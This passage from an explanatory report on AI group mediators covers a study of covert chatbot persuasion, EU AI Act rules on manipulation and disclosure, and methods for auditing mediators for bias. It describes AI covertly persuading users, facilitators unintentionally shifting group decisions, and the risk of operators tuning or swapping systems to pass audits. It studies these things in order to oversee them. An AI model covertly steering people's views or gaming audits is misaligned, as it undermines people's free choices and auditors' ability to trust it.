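A later experiment showed that researchers can study covert influence with people who have agreed to it in general terms. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot for everyday use and recruited 3,160 American voters, who knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information.

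After four weeks of ordinary use, some participants got a version that argued against their view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The rest kept the ordinary version for another eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation.

| Change in the intended direction | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
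|---|---|---|
| Attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Attitude (five-point scale) | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Support in a hypothetical vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The 1-point change could easily be zero, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7. The attitude scale, which is more sensitive, showed a small effect that was barely statistically significant.

The result was weak partly because the subject rarely came up. Only a third of the people with the covert version had encountered it after five weeks, so the researchers added economic news and conversation prompts for everyone. Even then, 40% never encountered it. This supports Simon's (2026) argument in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that AI's persuasive ability may be hard to turn into real-world influence.

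But rarity can't be the only reason. People whose earlier chats had offered the most openings (the top third) had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but were no more persuaded. The covert arguments were also brief, with a median of 54 words on the subject, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

The comparison somewhat favours open persuasion, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while a covert argument could be weeks old. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the previous 24 hours, the estimated effect on those who received an argument was 0.14 standard deviations, four times the headline figure but still well below the 0.36 for open persuasion.

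People given the covert version seemed slightly aware of the persuasion. They rated the chatbot about 0.13 points higher on a five-point scale for "trying to persuade" them, and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they trusted it as much as other people did and used it about as often, so a difference this small would be hard for any one user to act on.

### Would a trusted mediator have more influence?

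Neither result carries over directly to a mediator that a whole group trusts. The everyday chatbot had an opportunity to influence people only when someone mentioned money or work, while a mediator is present for the whole discussion of the question it might be used to influence. A biased mediator would therefore have many more opportunities, and people would often decide soon after reading its messages. It would still have to look neutral, which rules out the long one-sided arguments that worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues.

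Trust might make the influence stronger, but the evidence is weak. In Velez and colleagues' study, covert persuasion moved people who already trusted the chatbot by 0.060 standard deviations and the rest by 0.021, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hackenburg and colleagues' persuaders were all strangers to the people they talked to, so their study doesn't show whether an existing relationship would increase the effect.

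Other members of the group could help by challenging a misleading claim, which nobody can do in a private chat, but someone might also give in once the rest have accepted the mediator's suggestion. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) describes two studies in which 894 people had text discussions with an AI facilitator. They knew about the facilitator, which had instructions to stay neutral. Their views moved towards the motion by 0.15 points on a five-point scale. That is three times the shift from eight weeks of covert persuasion, but the discussion itself may have caused their shift. The researchers warn that someone could misuse such facilitators to steer decisions.

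A mediator can also change a decision without making a persuasive argument. Parisi and colleagues' facilitators moved money between charities by accident, and an operator could try to do the same on purpose.

Voting can magnify even a small influence. Suppose each member of a group independently has a 50% chance of supporting a proposal, and a mediator raises that chance by 1 or 21 percentage points. The proposal's chance of winning a majority becomes:

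| Group size | No influence | 1 point | 21 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people | 50% | 52% | 85% |
| 101 people | 50% | 58% | Almost 100% |

Real groups are rarely this evenly balanced, and their members influence one another, so these figures only illustrate how the effect grows. But a company that ran mediators in thousands of closely divided groups could change many decisions with a bias too small for any one group to detect.

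## What do law and professional rules require of an AI mediator?

In the European Union, the main duty is to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. EU law also bans manipulative AI, but only where significant harm is likely, so the ban would not cover most of the mediators described so far. Professional standards for mediation require more, including that the parties make free and informed choices, but they were written for human mediators and often lack the force of law.

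### What applies in December 2026

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) bans a few uses of AI, puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, and requires disclosure for some others. It distinguishes providers, who develop a system or market it under their own name, from deployers, who use it in their work. The rules take effect in stages, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed some of them in July 2026.

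| Provision | Subject | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(a) | Ban on harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 50(1) | Telling people they are interacting with an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 50(2) | Machine-readable marks on AI-generated text and media | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Annex III | High-risk uses, including some in dispute resolution and elections | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |

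One reason for the delay was that technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready. Only one had appeared by October 2026, according to the latest update of the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025). The delay may last longer for some mediators. If a provider markets a high-risk system before December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only after its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

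### The ban on manipulation

A case under Article 5(1)(a) has to meet all of these conditions:

1. Someone markets an AI system, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses a subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive technique.
3. The technique aims to distort the behaviour of a person or group materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
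4. They therefore make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
5. This causes significant harm to them or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, explain these terms but don't bind the courts. The Commission reads the ban narrowly, partly because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

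The Commission reads "purposefully" to include manipulation that no human intended. Citing Carroll and colleagues, it says a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training without anyone wanting it to. It makes an exception for "merely incidental" manipulation, as long as the provider has taken suitable precautions where significant harm is reasonably likely.

The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Its severity and reversibility matter, as do the number and vulnerability of the people it affects. The Commission doesn't list the loss of a free choice as a harm in its own right. The Act would allow a secret influence that left everyone better off, though Susser and colleagues would still call it manipulative.

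### Two test cases

Suppose organisations in the EU used two of the mediators described earlier in ordinary life. One is Parisi and colleagues' facilitator, which shifted money between charities without anyone intending it. The other is a set of undisclosed bots, like Shirado and Christakis's, that raise cooperation by offering people the chance to cut links to defectors.

| Condition | Facilitator | Undisclosed bots |
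|---|---|---|
| AI system | Yes | Probably not, if people wrote all the rules |
| Banned technique | Doubtful | Probably, if they pose as people |
| Impaired decision | Unsettled | Doubtful, because the offers are accurate |
| Different decision | Yes, on average | Yes, on average |
| Significant harm | Usually missing | Missing in the game, possible at work |

The facilitator's provider could argue that the shift was incidental, but that defence gets weaker if the provider knows about the shift and does nothing. Accurate summaries wouldn't be a complete defence either, because the Commission draws on EU consumer law, under which accurate information can still mislead people if its presentation distorts their decision. But the Commission also excludes minor influence and lawful persuasion, and nobody knows whether a court would count repeating one person's proposal as either.

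Showing significant harm is the bigger obstacle. If a city used the facilitator to divide €1 million among three charities, and one lost 5.5 percentage points as in the experiment, that charity would receive €55,000 less and the other two would together receive €55,000 more. A court would have to decide whether moving money between good causes can be a significant harm.

Shirado and Christakis's bots, which came closest to a clear case of manipulation, may not meet the first condition because they might not count as AI. A recital to the Act (one of the explanatory paragraphs before its articles) excludes systems that follow only rules defined by people, as these bots did. McKee and colleagues' neural planner would count as AI, but the short formula that imitated it might not.

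If a language model ran the bots, the Act would cover them, and posing as human could be a deceptive technique. Harm to people who are cut off would count even though the bots never addressed them, because the Act covers harm to "another person". In the game they lost a few dollars at most, but someone who lost a place in a project at work might have a real case. The benefit to the rest of the team would be no defence, though that person would still have to show that the deception impaired their colleagues' decisions.

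A mediator not covered by this ban can still break other laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that EU rules on personal data and online platforms already restrict manipulative practices. Another part of Article 5 bans inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. According to *Prohibited practices*, a summary by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, this second ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a voice or a face. A mediator could therefore look for anger in the text of a workplace dispute but not in a recording of it.

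### Telling people they are dealing with an AI

Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act requires providers to design any AI that interacts directly with people so that those people know, by the start of the interaction, that it is an AI. The rule applies regardless of harm or intent, and breaking it can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Disclosure sometimes reduces cooperation, but the rule makes no exception for mediators that work better in secret.

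The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give enough examples to work out how the rule would probably treat different mediators:

| Mediator | Does Article 50(1) require disclosure? |
|---|---|
| Facilitator posting in a group chat | Yes |
| Language-model bot taking part as a member | Yes |
| Bot following a few hand-written rules | Probably not, because it may not be AI |
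| Planner recommending links | Probably not, because recommender systems fall outside the rule |
| Tool that suggests rewordings to one person | Yes to that person, but not to the partner who receives the message |

The most surprising gap is that the rule does not cover the planner, even though the planner can reshape a whole group. The rule depends on whether an AI converses with people, which is a poor measure of its influence.

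The Commission regards notices in the terms and conditions and general statements such as "Services on this website use AI" as insufficient. Telling a group that some of its members may be bots would probably be insufficient too. This is a problem for Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' suggestion that people could agree in advance to meet bots without being told who is a bot. Providers can skip the notice if it is obvious that people are dealing with an AI, but only when there is almost no doubt about it.

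Article 50(1) of the Act requires providers to disclose that a mediator is an AI, but not what it is trying to achieve. The European Commission's (2026) guidelines add that AI agents should reveal whom they act for, which would help people facing someone else's negotiating agent. A facilitator could still comply by announcing that it is an AI, without mentioning that its developer trained it to maximise agreement. The guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission approved them in July 2026 only as a draft, to apply once it had formally adopted them in all EU languages.

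Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated text, including what AI mediators write, in a way that software can detect. Tools that only assist with standard editing are exempt. A council that published an AI-written summary of a public consultation would also have to label it as AI-generated, unless a person had reviewed it and someone took editorial responsibility. This second exception relies on the reviewer to notice what the summary left out.

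California's bot-disclosure law, passed in 2018 as Senate Bill 1001, covers simpler programs than the EU's law does, but for far fewer purposes. It defines a bot as an account that runs almost entirely without a person, so it includes programs that follow hand-written rules. It forbids using a bot online to mislead someone in California about the bot's artificial identity, but only if the aim is to deceive them about the content of the communication in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election. A bot used to encourage cooperation, or to discuss how to divide money among charities, would normally serve neither purpose.

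### Mediating disputes and votes

Annex III includes AI that helps a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case, and AI used "in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution". Most of the facilitators in this report don't do this kind of work. For example, the AI in Hale and Gratch's jersey dispute proposed trades without interpreting any law. A mediator that told two sides what a court would probably award would be much closer to what Annex III describes.

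According to another recital, such systems are high-risk when the outcome has legal effects for the parties. This clearly covers a binding arbitration award. A mediated settlement can also be a binding contract, but the parties create it by agreeing, so it is unclear whether the recital applies to it.

The annex also lists AI intended to influence an election, a referendum or how people vote in one. Votes within a team or a charity's board don't count, however important. A mediator used in public discussions before a referendum would qualify if its provider intended it to win support for one side, but probably not if the provider intended it only to improve the discussion, even if it shifted opinion by accident.

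A planner used at work could be high-risk because the annex also covers AI that allocates tasks based on people's behaviour or personal traits. From December 2027, providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep technical documentation and allow human oversight.

### The standards for human mediators

In the United States, the best-known professional rules are the Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators, which the American Arbitration Association, the American Bar Association and the Association for Conflict Resolution revised in 2005. They become law only where a court or regulator adopts them.

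Their first principle is self-determination. The parties should make "free and informed choices as to process and outcome". This principle also covers informed consent and lets the parties withdraw at any stage. Mediators must not undermine this freedom to achieve a higher settlement rate. That rule would be awkward for an AI whose training rewarded agreement, because the AI would have learned to raise the settlement rate or something like it.

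Mediators must also be impartial, avoiding favouritism in both appearance and fact. This is harder than it sounds when a mediator knows what both sides want. In the jersey dispute, giving no refund and leaving the buyer's bad review online was worth 14 points to the buyer and 39 to the average seller. Suppose the buyer instead removes the review in return for a partial refund, and that half a refund is worth half the points:

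| Refund | Buyer | Average seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 14.25 | 59.25 | 73.5 |
| 50% | 28.5 | 49.5 | 78 |
| 75% | 42.75 | 39.75 | 82.5 |
| 100% | 57 | 30 | 87 |

Both sides would prefer any of the first three deals to no refund, but a mediator that suggests 25% gives nearly all the benefit to the seller, and suggesting 75% gives nearly all of it to the buyer. Maximising the total doesn't solve this, because it leads to a full refund, which leaves the seller with less than the 39 points they would get from paying nothing and keeping the bad review. An AI could follow a neutral-looking formula and still favour one side every time.

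Confidentiality rules also bar a mediator who meets one side privately from passing on what they learn, "directly or indirectly", without that person's consent. If the AI proposes a refund in return for removing the review, the seller can infer that the buyer doesn't care much about the review, and might then hold out for a smaller refund. Human mediators run the same risk, but they can ask permission before suggesting an idea. An AI that calculates every proposal from both sides' private priorities would need permission to use that information, and each side would need to understand what the AI's proposals could reveal.

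The parties also have to trust whoever stores the conversation. Legal protection for what people say in mediation may not extend to an AI. The US Uniform Mediation Act, a model law that some states have adopted, defines a mediator as "an individual", and the EU's 2008 directive on mediation describes a mediator as a "third person". If a dispute later went to court, one side might try to obtain the AI's records, and these laws might not prevent it.

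The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators' *Guideline on the Use of AI in Arbitration* (2025) warns arbitrators against handing their decisions to AI. That rule is sensible for arbitrators because they decide cases. Mediators instead influence the parties through questions, summaries and proposals, so a rule about who makes the final decision would not limit most of an AI mediator's power.

### When researchers may deceive people

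The Act exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The European Commission says, for example, that researchers testing whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation don't have to disclose the AI. Many of the experiments in this report would probably qualify if repeated in the EU. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a commercial chatbot used in a study, since it wasn't developed specifically for research.

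Research-ethics rules still apply. The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows deception only if the study's likely value justifies it and no effective alternative without deception is feasible. Researchers must explain the deception as early as they can, preferably at the end of a person's participation and no later than the end of data collection. They must also let people withdraw their data.

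The US federal rules for research on people, known as the Common Rule, exempt brief, harmless experiments with consenting adults from most requirements. Their examples include playing an online game and dividing a small amount of cash. The exemption allows deception if participants agree beforehand that they may be misled about the purpose of the research. Velez and colleagues' test of covert persuasion followed a similar principle, but the Zurich experiment on Reddit did not.

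For studies outside the exemption, an ethics board can waive some or all of the usual consent requirements. Among other conditions, the risk must be minimal, the study must be impracticable without the waiver, and the waiver must not harm participants' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, researchers must also give participants the relevant information afterwards.

These rules assume that a debriefing can largely undo the effects of deception, which is harder when a group has acted together. Researchers can tell three people that a facilitator influenced how they divided a budget among charities, but the charities may already have the money. A participant who withdraws their data still can't undo their part in a joint decision. It would be safer to debrief the group before its decision takes effect and let the members vote again.

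## How could an AI mediator be audited for legitimacy?

An outsider could audit an AI mediator by examining who gave it its objective, how it treated people, what it changed, and what people could do if they objected. Many of the tests need few resources, and researchers have run some of them on real political text. A live comparison needs more, because detecting small shifts in what groups decide can take hundreds of groups.

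### Four things to examine

Political theorists often divide legitimacy into three kinds, which Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, apply to the European Union. Input legitimacy comes from people taking part and the government responding to them. Output legitimacy comes from good results. Throughput legitimacy concerns what happens in between, including whether decision-makers are accountable and whether the process is transparent, inclusive and open. The same categories can organise an audit of a mediator:

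| Part of the audit | Questions | Kind of legitimacy |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Who chose the objective, and who agreed to it? | Input |
| Process | Who got a hearing, and what did the AI say? | Throughput |
| Outcome | What changed, and for whom? | Output |
| Remedy | Can people contest a result or leave? | Throughput, because it makes the operator accountable |

Scholars often assume that good results can make up for a lack of participation, or the reverse. Schmidt and Wood argue that a good procedure can't make up for poor results or a lack of participation, while a bad procedure can cast doubt on both the results and the participation. An auditor who found nothing wrong in a mediator's transcripts would therefore still need to ask whether anyone had agreed to use the mediator. They also warn against treating the criteria as a checklist, because the criteria can conflict. For example,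 publishing everything participants wrote would make a discussion more transparent, but some people might say less.

To check the mediator's mandate, an auditor would mostly need documents showing its instructions, the score it was trained to maximise, and who approved them. Even an objective that looks neutral can be contested. Tessler and colleagues describe how the United States once allocated donated kidneys by time on the waiting list and expected years of life gained. Patients and others objected that this could disadvantage older people and ignore medical urgency. After public consultation, a new formula weighed ten factors, but the process took 20 years.

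*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* suggests a quicker way to settle the objective of a system that writes group statements. The system would score each candidate statement on predicted endorsement, coverage of the main opinion groups, and representation of minorities, and subtract points for leaving out important criticisms. Facilitators and participants' representatives would agree in advance how much each part could count. These weights can change which statement wins. Suppose statement A scores 0.8 for endorsement and 0.4 for minority representation, while statement B scores 0.7 for both. A wins if only endorsement counts, but B wins if minority representation makes up more than a quarter of the score. An auditor could check whether the system used the agreed weights, but the proposal has not yet produced any results.

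### Comparing decisions with and without the mediator

The main way to test outcomes is to compare mediated groups with groups that have no mediator. Auditors have to compare each decision separately, because the average level of agreement can stay the same while money moves from one charity to another, as Parisi and colleagues found. The facilitators in that study tended to cause larger shifts for charities whose allocations varied more from person to person, so auditors might start with decisions on which opinion is unsettled.

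An auditor can help locate the cause of a shift by changing one part of the mediator at a time, either the model or its instructions. When Parisi and colleagues changed the facilitator's instructions, people's use of words such as "because", "agree" and "we" stayed about the same, even though allocations of money had shifted under both sets of instructions. An auditor who checked only how people talked could therefore have missed that shift. Swapping the model changed people's language more. People with Gemini used about 2.7 words associated with reasoning, compared with about 2.0 for people with the other models.

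Running these tests on simulated people would be cheaper, but passing them would be weak evidence that a mediator is legitimate. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* cites studies in which groups of language models behaved differently from human groups and did not capture how conflicts develop. Simulations are better suited to finding suspicious cases to test with people.

### Reversing and removing opinions

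When a mediator writes a statement from people's written opinions, an auditor can change the opinions and run the mediator again. One test reverses everybody's position. Suppose three people favour a proposal and two oppose it. The auditor scores the mediator's statement from −1 (against the proposal) to 1 (for it), then rewrites the opinions so that the three oppose the proposal and the two favour it, keeping length and style as similar as possible.

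| Opinions | Even-handed mediator | Slanted mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Three for, two against | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Three against, two for | −0.2 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 0.2 |

The average of the two results would reveal a slant, because an even-handed mediator should lean equally far each way. The first result alone wouldn't, since a statement that leans towards the majority may be fair.

The same approach can show whose opinion counts most. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) varies the stance of each source given to a language model and measures how far the output moves. A source's share of influence is its effect divided by the sum of all the effects. In a group of five, equal treatment would give each person a share of about 20%. If fluent writers had 30% each and clumsy writers had 10%, the mediator would be rewarding style.

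These tests need a measure that detects when a statement reverses someone's position, and many standard measures don't. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary argument about whether to spend more on doughnuts. BERTScore, a common measure of similarity in meaning, gave 0.72 to a summary that swapped two speakers' positions and 0.62 to an accurate paraphrase. Scoring each speaker separately reversed the ranking, with 0.50 for the swapped summary and 0.56 for the paraphrase.

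Another test removes one person's contribution and generates the statement again. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* calls this "knockout regeneration". If the statement doesn't change, that person may have had no influence. But language models often write something different each time, so the auditor should compare many statements generated with the contribution to many generated without it. Removing one person's contribution can also be misleading when two people make the same point, because the other person's version may be enough to keep that point in the statement. The auditor should therefore also remove the contributions of everyone who shares a view at the same time.

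These tests are harder to run on a live conversation, where changing one message could change everything that follows. An auditor could replay a transcript to a certain point, alter or remove a message, and see what the facilitator would write next. This would reveal bias in the next message but not its effect on the group.

### Do minority views survive?

Cunningham and colleagues show how an outsider can check whether a summary leaves people out. They had five language models summarise 50 European Parliament debates containing 1,242 speeches. A different model then read only the summary and tried to reconstruct what each speaker had said. An accurate reconstruction meant that the summary had represented that speaker well. Three human experts checked a sample of the reconstructions and judged 96% of them accurate and complete.

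Most of the models represented speakers less well if they spoke in the middle of a debate. Speakers of languages other than English also tended to fare worse, and left-of-centre parties fared better than others. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not significantly change the bias related to speaking order. Summarising each speech first and then combining the summaries reduced that bias, but differences between parties and languages remained.

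The language result also shows how an audit's tools can mislead auditors. Speakers of less common languages scored lower even when the models worked from official English translations. The summaries may have been unfair to these speakers, but the translations or the program that compared texts across languages could also have lost some meaning.

Auditors must also decide who counts as a minority. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) compares two definitions, using 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes life. The first definition covers people who thought most Americans disagreed with them, and the second covers people whose written opinions were unusual, according to a program that compares texts. Each person received a score from 0 to 1 for how well summaries represented their views. The first group scored up to 0.08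 lower than other people on tariffs and about 0.02 lower on AI. For the second group, the average gaps were 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. The gap almost disappeared when the researchers chose people at random instead.

The two minorities overlapped by less than 10%, so an audit that used only one definition could miss unfairness to the other group. Someone who wrote that they weren't sure about tariffs might feel alone while holding a common view, and someone with a very unusual argument might not realise that it was unusual. Tessler and colleagues used a third definition, the smaller side of a yes-or-no question, when they measured the weights for the Habermas Machine. They acknowledge that this kind of measure is imperfect, because a good statement may reframe the issue instead of landing between the two sides.

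Auditors can apply a more exact test when a platform selects comments instead of writing a summary. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) uses a condition from voting theory called justified representation. Suppose 100 people take part and the platform displays five comments. If any 20 people approve of the same comment, at least one of them must approve of a displayed comment. In an experiment with comments about campus protests, enforcing this rule improved representation without making the selected comments worse on other measures of quality. The rule is a minimum standard, because the other 19 people might approve of nothing on display.

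### Feeling included and being included

An auditor should ask people whether they felt heard, but also needs to measure what happened to their contributions. The facilitators in the charity experiments made some people feel included without making participation more equal. An auditor could measure how much each person said, how often others responded to their proposals, and how often the mediator repeated those proposals. Message counts alone would understate the influence of a quiet person whose one suggestion became the group's plan.

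Starke and Lünich (2020) warn in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* that voters might reject even a fair, transparent system that produced good decisions. They asked 572 people about three ways of setting the EU's annual budget: politicians deciding alone, AI deciding alone, and politicians choosing among AI suggestions. Respondents considered the existing arrangement, in which politicians decide alone, the most democratic. They rated the process and its results about as highly when politicians used AI suggestions, but tended to see decisions by AI alone as illegitimate.

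If people feel included but have little influence, the operator shouldn't advertise the mediator as inclusive. If they have influence but don't feel that they do, the operator may need to explain the process better or put a person in charge of it.

### Tracing and challenging a statement

People can contest a statement more easily if they can see where it came from. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes recording which contributions each clause drew on. A program would divide the statement into clauses and look for contributions with a similar meaning. Knockout tests would then check whether those contributions had influenced the clause. People could look up what became of their comment or ask why a particular clause was there, and the system would attach a confidence level to each answer.

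The proposal includes an imaginary transport consultation with 200 participants, 12 of whom want better access for disabled people. The draft statement mentions "inclusive design" but not wheelchair-accessible vehicles. Its closest match to the 12 participants' comments scores 0.52, below the suggested warning level of 0.7. One of the 12 challenges the clause, the system offers three alternative wordings, and the participant chooses one.

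Some of the proposed safeguards look weaker in this example. Forcing the group to reconsider a statement would take objections from 20% of participants, or 40 people, so the 12 couldn't do it without help, although a human facilitator could veto the statement. The proposal also gives people in smaller groups more challenges per round, using the formula 3 + 2(1 − *p*), where *p* is the group's share of participants. But each of the 12 would get only 4.88 challenges, compared with 4 for someone in a group of 100.

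Nobody has yet shown that these measures make a mediator more legitimate. The proposal suggests testing this by comparing the full system with versions that lack provenance or the ability to challenge. An audit of a working system should also check whether people use the remedy, since few Habermolt users corrected their AI delegates. An auditor could submit both justified and unjustified challenges, then record how long the operator takes to respond and how many it decides correctly.

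Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026), in *Rules Before Oracles*, would rule out mediators whose choices people can't recalculate. They consider polls where people submit more arguments than anyone can read, so a program must choose which ones each voter sees. Their program follows a published rule based on who endorsed each argument and which arguments support or rebut one another. The same public data and settings always produce the same selection, and each voter can change the settings. Someone who suspected bias could rerun the rule and either find an error in the data or object to the rule.

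In about 17,000 simulated runs, the rule's selections came within about 3.5 percentage points of covering as many of the available reasons as possible. Random selection covered about as many when every simulated participant gave proper reasons, but the rule did better when some submissions contained none. The rule also put useful arguments earlier in the list. It was still vulnerable to people who flooded the poll with similar arguments.

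Syed and colleagues object to the Habermas Machine on the grounds that an opaque mediator is like a vote count that nobody can check. Such a count would be unacceptable in a binding decision even if it were accurate. The objection is strong when a language model chooses what voters see before a binding vote. It is weaker when the group can read the model's entire output, criticise it and vote it down, although people still can't see the drafts the system discarded.

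### Can a language model do the scoring?

Human raters are slow and expensive, so auditors will be tempted to let a language model score the discussions. How well this works depends on what they ask it to judge. Models are good at simple labels, such as whether a statement is for or against a proposal. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) compares a model with individual human raters on 40 statements, using the average of three other raters as the standard. In 160 comparisons, the model was closer to that average 36 times and the human 10 times, with 114 ties. Models may also recognise subtler features. *Can AI Gauge Deliberative Quality?* (Frey, Puschmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that models can reliably detect features such as emotion and storytelling, and applies one model to 64,223 German-language comments about climate change.

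Judging whether a summary represents somebody fairly is harder. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* collected opinions from 4,500 people, who each then rated a summary of other people's opinions on the same question. The correlation between language models' ratings and people's ratings never exceeded 0.4. A smaller model trained on the human ratings did better, at about 0.48. Only one person gave each rating, so some of the disagreement may reflect differences between people. But models with correlations this low could easily misjudge an individual case. The gaps between minority and majority opinions described earlier come from the smaller model's ratings.

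It also matters whose judgment the model is supposed to match. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one model's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings from three experts and five crowdworkers. The correlation was between 0.43 and 0.61 for the experts, but only 0.03 to 0.07 for the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers weren't rating at random, and making the model 64 times larger didn't close the gap. A mediator's operator could therefore report that its automated judge "agrees with humans" when it agrees with experts but not with the people the mediator serves.

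For now, language models are useful for counting and labelling, but people should judge fairness. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* recommends the same division of work and suggests checking that the human raters agree with one another (Krippendorff's alpha above 0.7). Scorers shouldn't know which discussions had a mediator, and the model that ran the discussions shouldn't be the only one scoring them.

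### How many groups does an audit need?

Suppose a city wants to use an AI facilitator to help panels of three residents divide neighbourhood funds, and an auditor wants to know whether it changes how much they spend on repairs. A simple design would be:

1. The auditor publishes the question, the number of panels and the largest shift that would be acceptable.
2. Each panel divides two similar budgets, each with a repair project and two other projects. It has the facilitator for one of them, and chance decides which one and in what order.
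3. For each panel, the auditor subtracts the share spent on repairs without the facilitator from the share spent with it.
4. The auditor averages these differences over all the panels.

Because each panel serves as its own comparison, the number of panels needed is approximately

(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / *d*².

Here *d* is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, which measures how much they vary from panel to panel. The value of *z*₁ depends on the risk of a false alarm the auditor accepts, and is 1.96 for the usual 5%. The value of *z*₂ depends on the desired chance of detecting a real shift, and is 0.84 for 80%. With these values, the top of the fraction is about 7.85.

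If the standard deviation is 20 percentage points, a shift of 4 points gives *d* = 0.2. The last column gives the number of panels for an auditor who tests nine outcomes instead of one:

| Shift to detect | *d* | Panels for one outcome | Panels for nine outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.5 | 32 | 53 |
| 4 points | 0.2 | 197 | 327 |
| 2 points | 0.1 | 785 | 1,307 |

Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many panels. A pilot with 30 panels would probably detect a shift of 10 points, but it would detect a shift of 2 points less than one time in ten. Even a 2-point shift would move €20,000 if the panels were dividing €1 million.

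Testing nine outcomes instead of one raises the chance of a false alarm. If the facilitator had no effect and the tests were independent, each with a 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by nine, but with a stricter threshold, it takes more panels to detect the same effect. Alternatively, the auditor could use a pilot to find the most suspicious outcome and then test only that one with new panels.

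Auditors also need to allow for dropouts. Parisi and colleagues compared each of two facilitators with no facilitator, and aimed to detect an effect of 0.19 on consensus. The formula gives 264 groups for this, after a correction for the two comparisons. They recruited 796 people, enough for 265 groups, but only 225 groups finished. An auditor who lost panels at the same rate would have to recruit about 232 to end up with 197.

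The charity results were also limited because each group saw each of the nine charities only once, so no group divided money for the same charity both with and without a facilitator. Comparisons for each charity were between different groups, with an average of about 75 groups in each condition. A sample that size can reliably detect only differences of nearly half a standard deviation or more, so smaller shifts in other charities could have been missed. The city's auditor avoids this problem by including a repair project in both budgets, but the projects must be similar enough to compare.

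If the audit finds no significant shift, the auditor should report how large a shift it could have missed. In this example, the 95% margin of error is about 2.8 points with 197 panels and about 1.4 with 785. A city that had decided to tolerate a shift of no more than 2 points couldn't rely on the smaller audit, even if the measured average shift was zero.

### Baselines, access and independence

A group without a mediator is a useful comparison, but it isn't neutral. The most confident person may dominate it, and the first proposal may get too much attention. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) points out that any program that selects opinions also has to favour some kinds over others. An audit can show that a mediator moved money towards repairs, but people have to decide whether that made the result better or worse. Also comparing the mediator with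 a trained human facilitator, or with arguments shown in random order, would show whether the shift is specific to the AI.

Private conversations are harder to check, because people can't see what the mediator tells the others. An auditor could read the logs, but people may be less frank if they know this. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes the same conflict in tracing who contributed what, and suggests letting people choose how much others can see. Auditors could also recruit volunteers to stage a dispute using the real system. This would protect real parties, but the mediator might behave differently when people have a lot to lose.

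An audit also goes out of date when the operator changes the model or its instructions. Repeating a trial with hundreds of panels after every update would be impractical, but the tests that reverse and remove opinions could run automatically on a fixed set of examples. A large change in the results would be a reason to suspend the update and test it with people. The auditor should keep some examples secret so that the developer can't tune the mediator to pass. Tessler and colleagues call for continuous monitoring, with people able to intervene when a mediator stops working as intended.

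An operator that pays its own auditor may choose someone lenient, limit the questions or bury an unwelcome report. A city that buys a mediator could reduce these risks by choosing the auditor itself, charging the operator for the work and requiring publication whatever the result. The auditor would also need direct access to the system and its logs, since the operator could otherwise supply a version for testing that behaves better than the one in use. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* calls for independent audits with access to the logs, and for exit surveys in which people say whether anyone properly dealt with their challenges.

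Syed and colleagues point out that even a published rule leaves some power with whoever runs the server, because the operator decides which contributions are in the database. They propose giving participants their own copies of the data, so that each person's computer can apply the rule. That could work for choosing which arguments people see. But most facilitators and drafting systems depend on a large language model that few participants could run or inspect, so their users would still need an auditor they trust.
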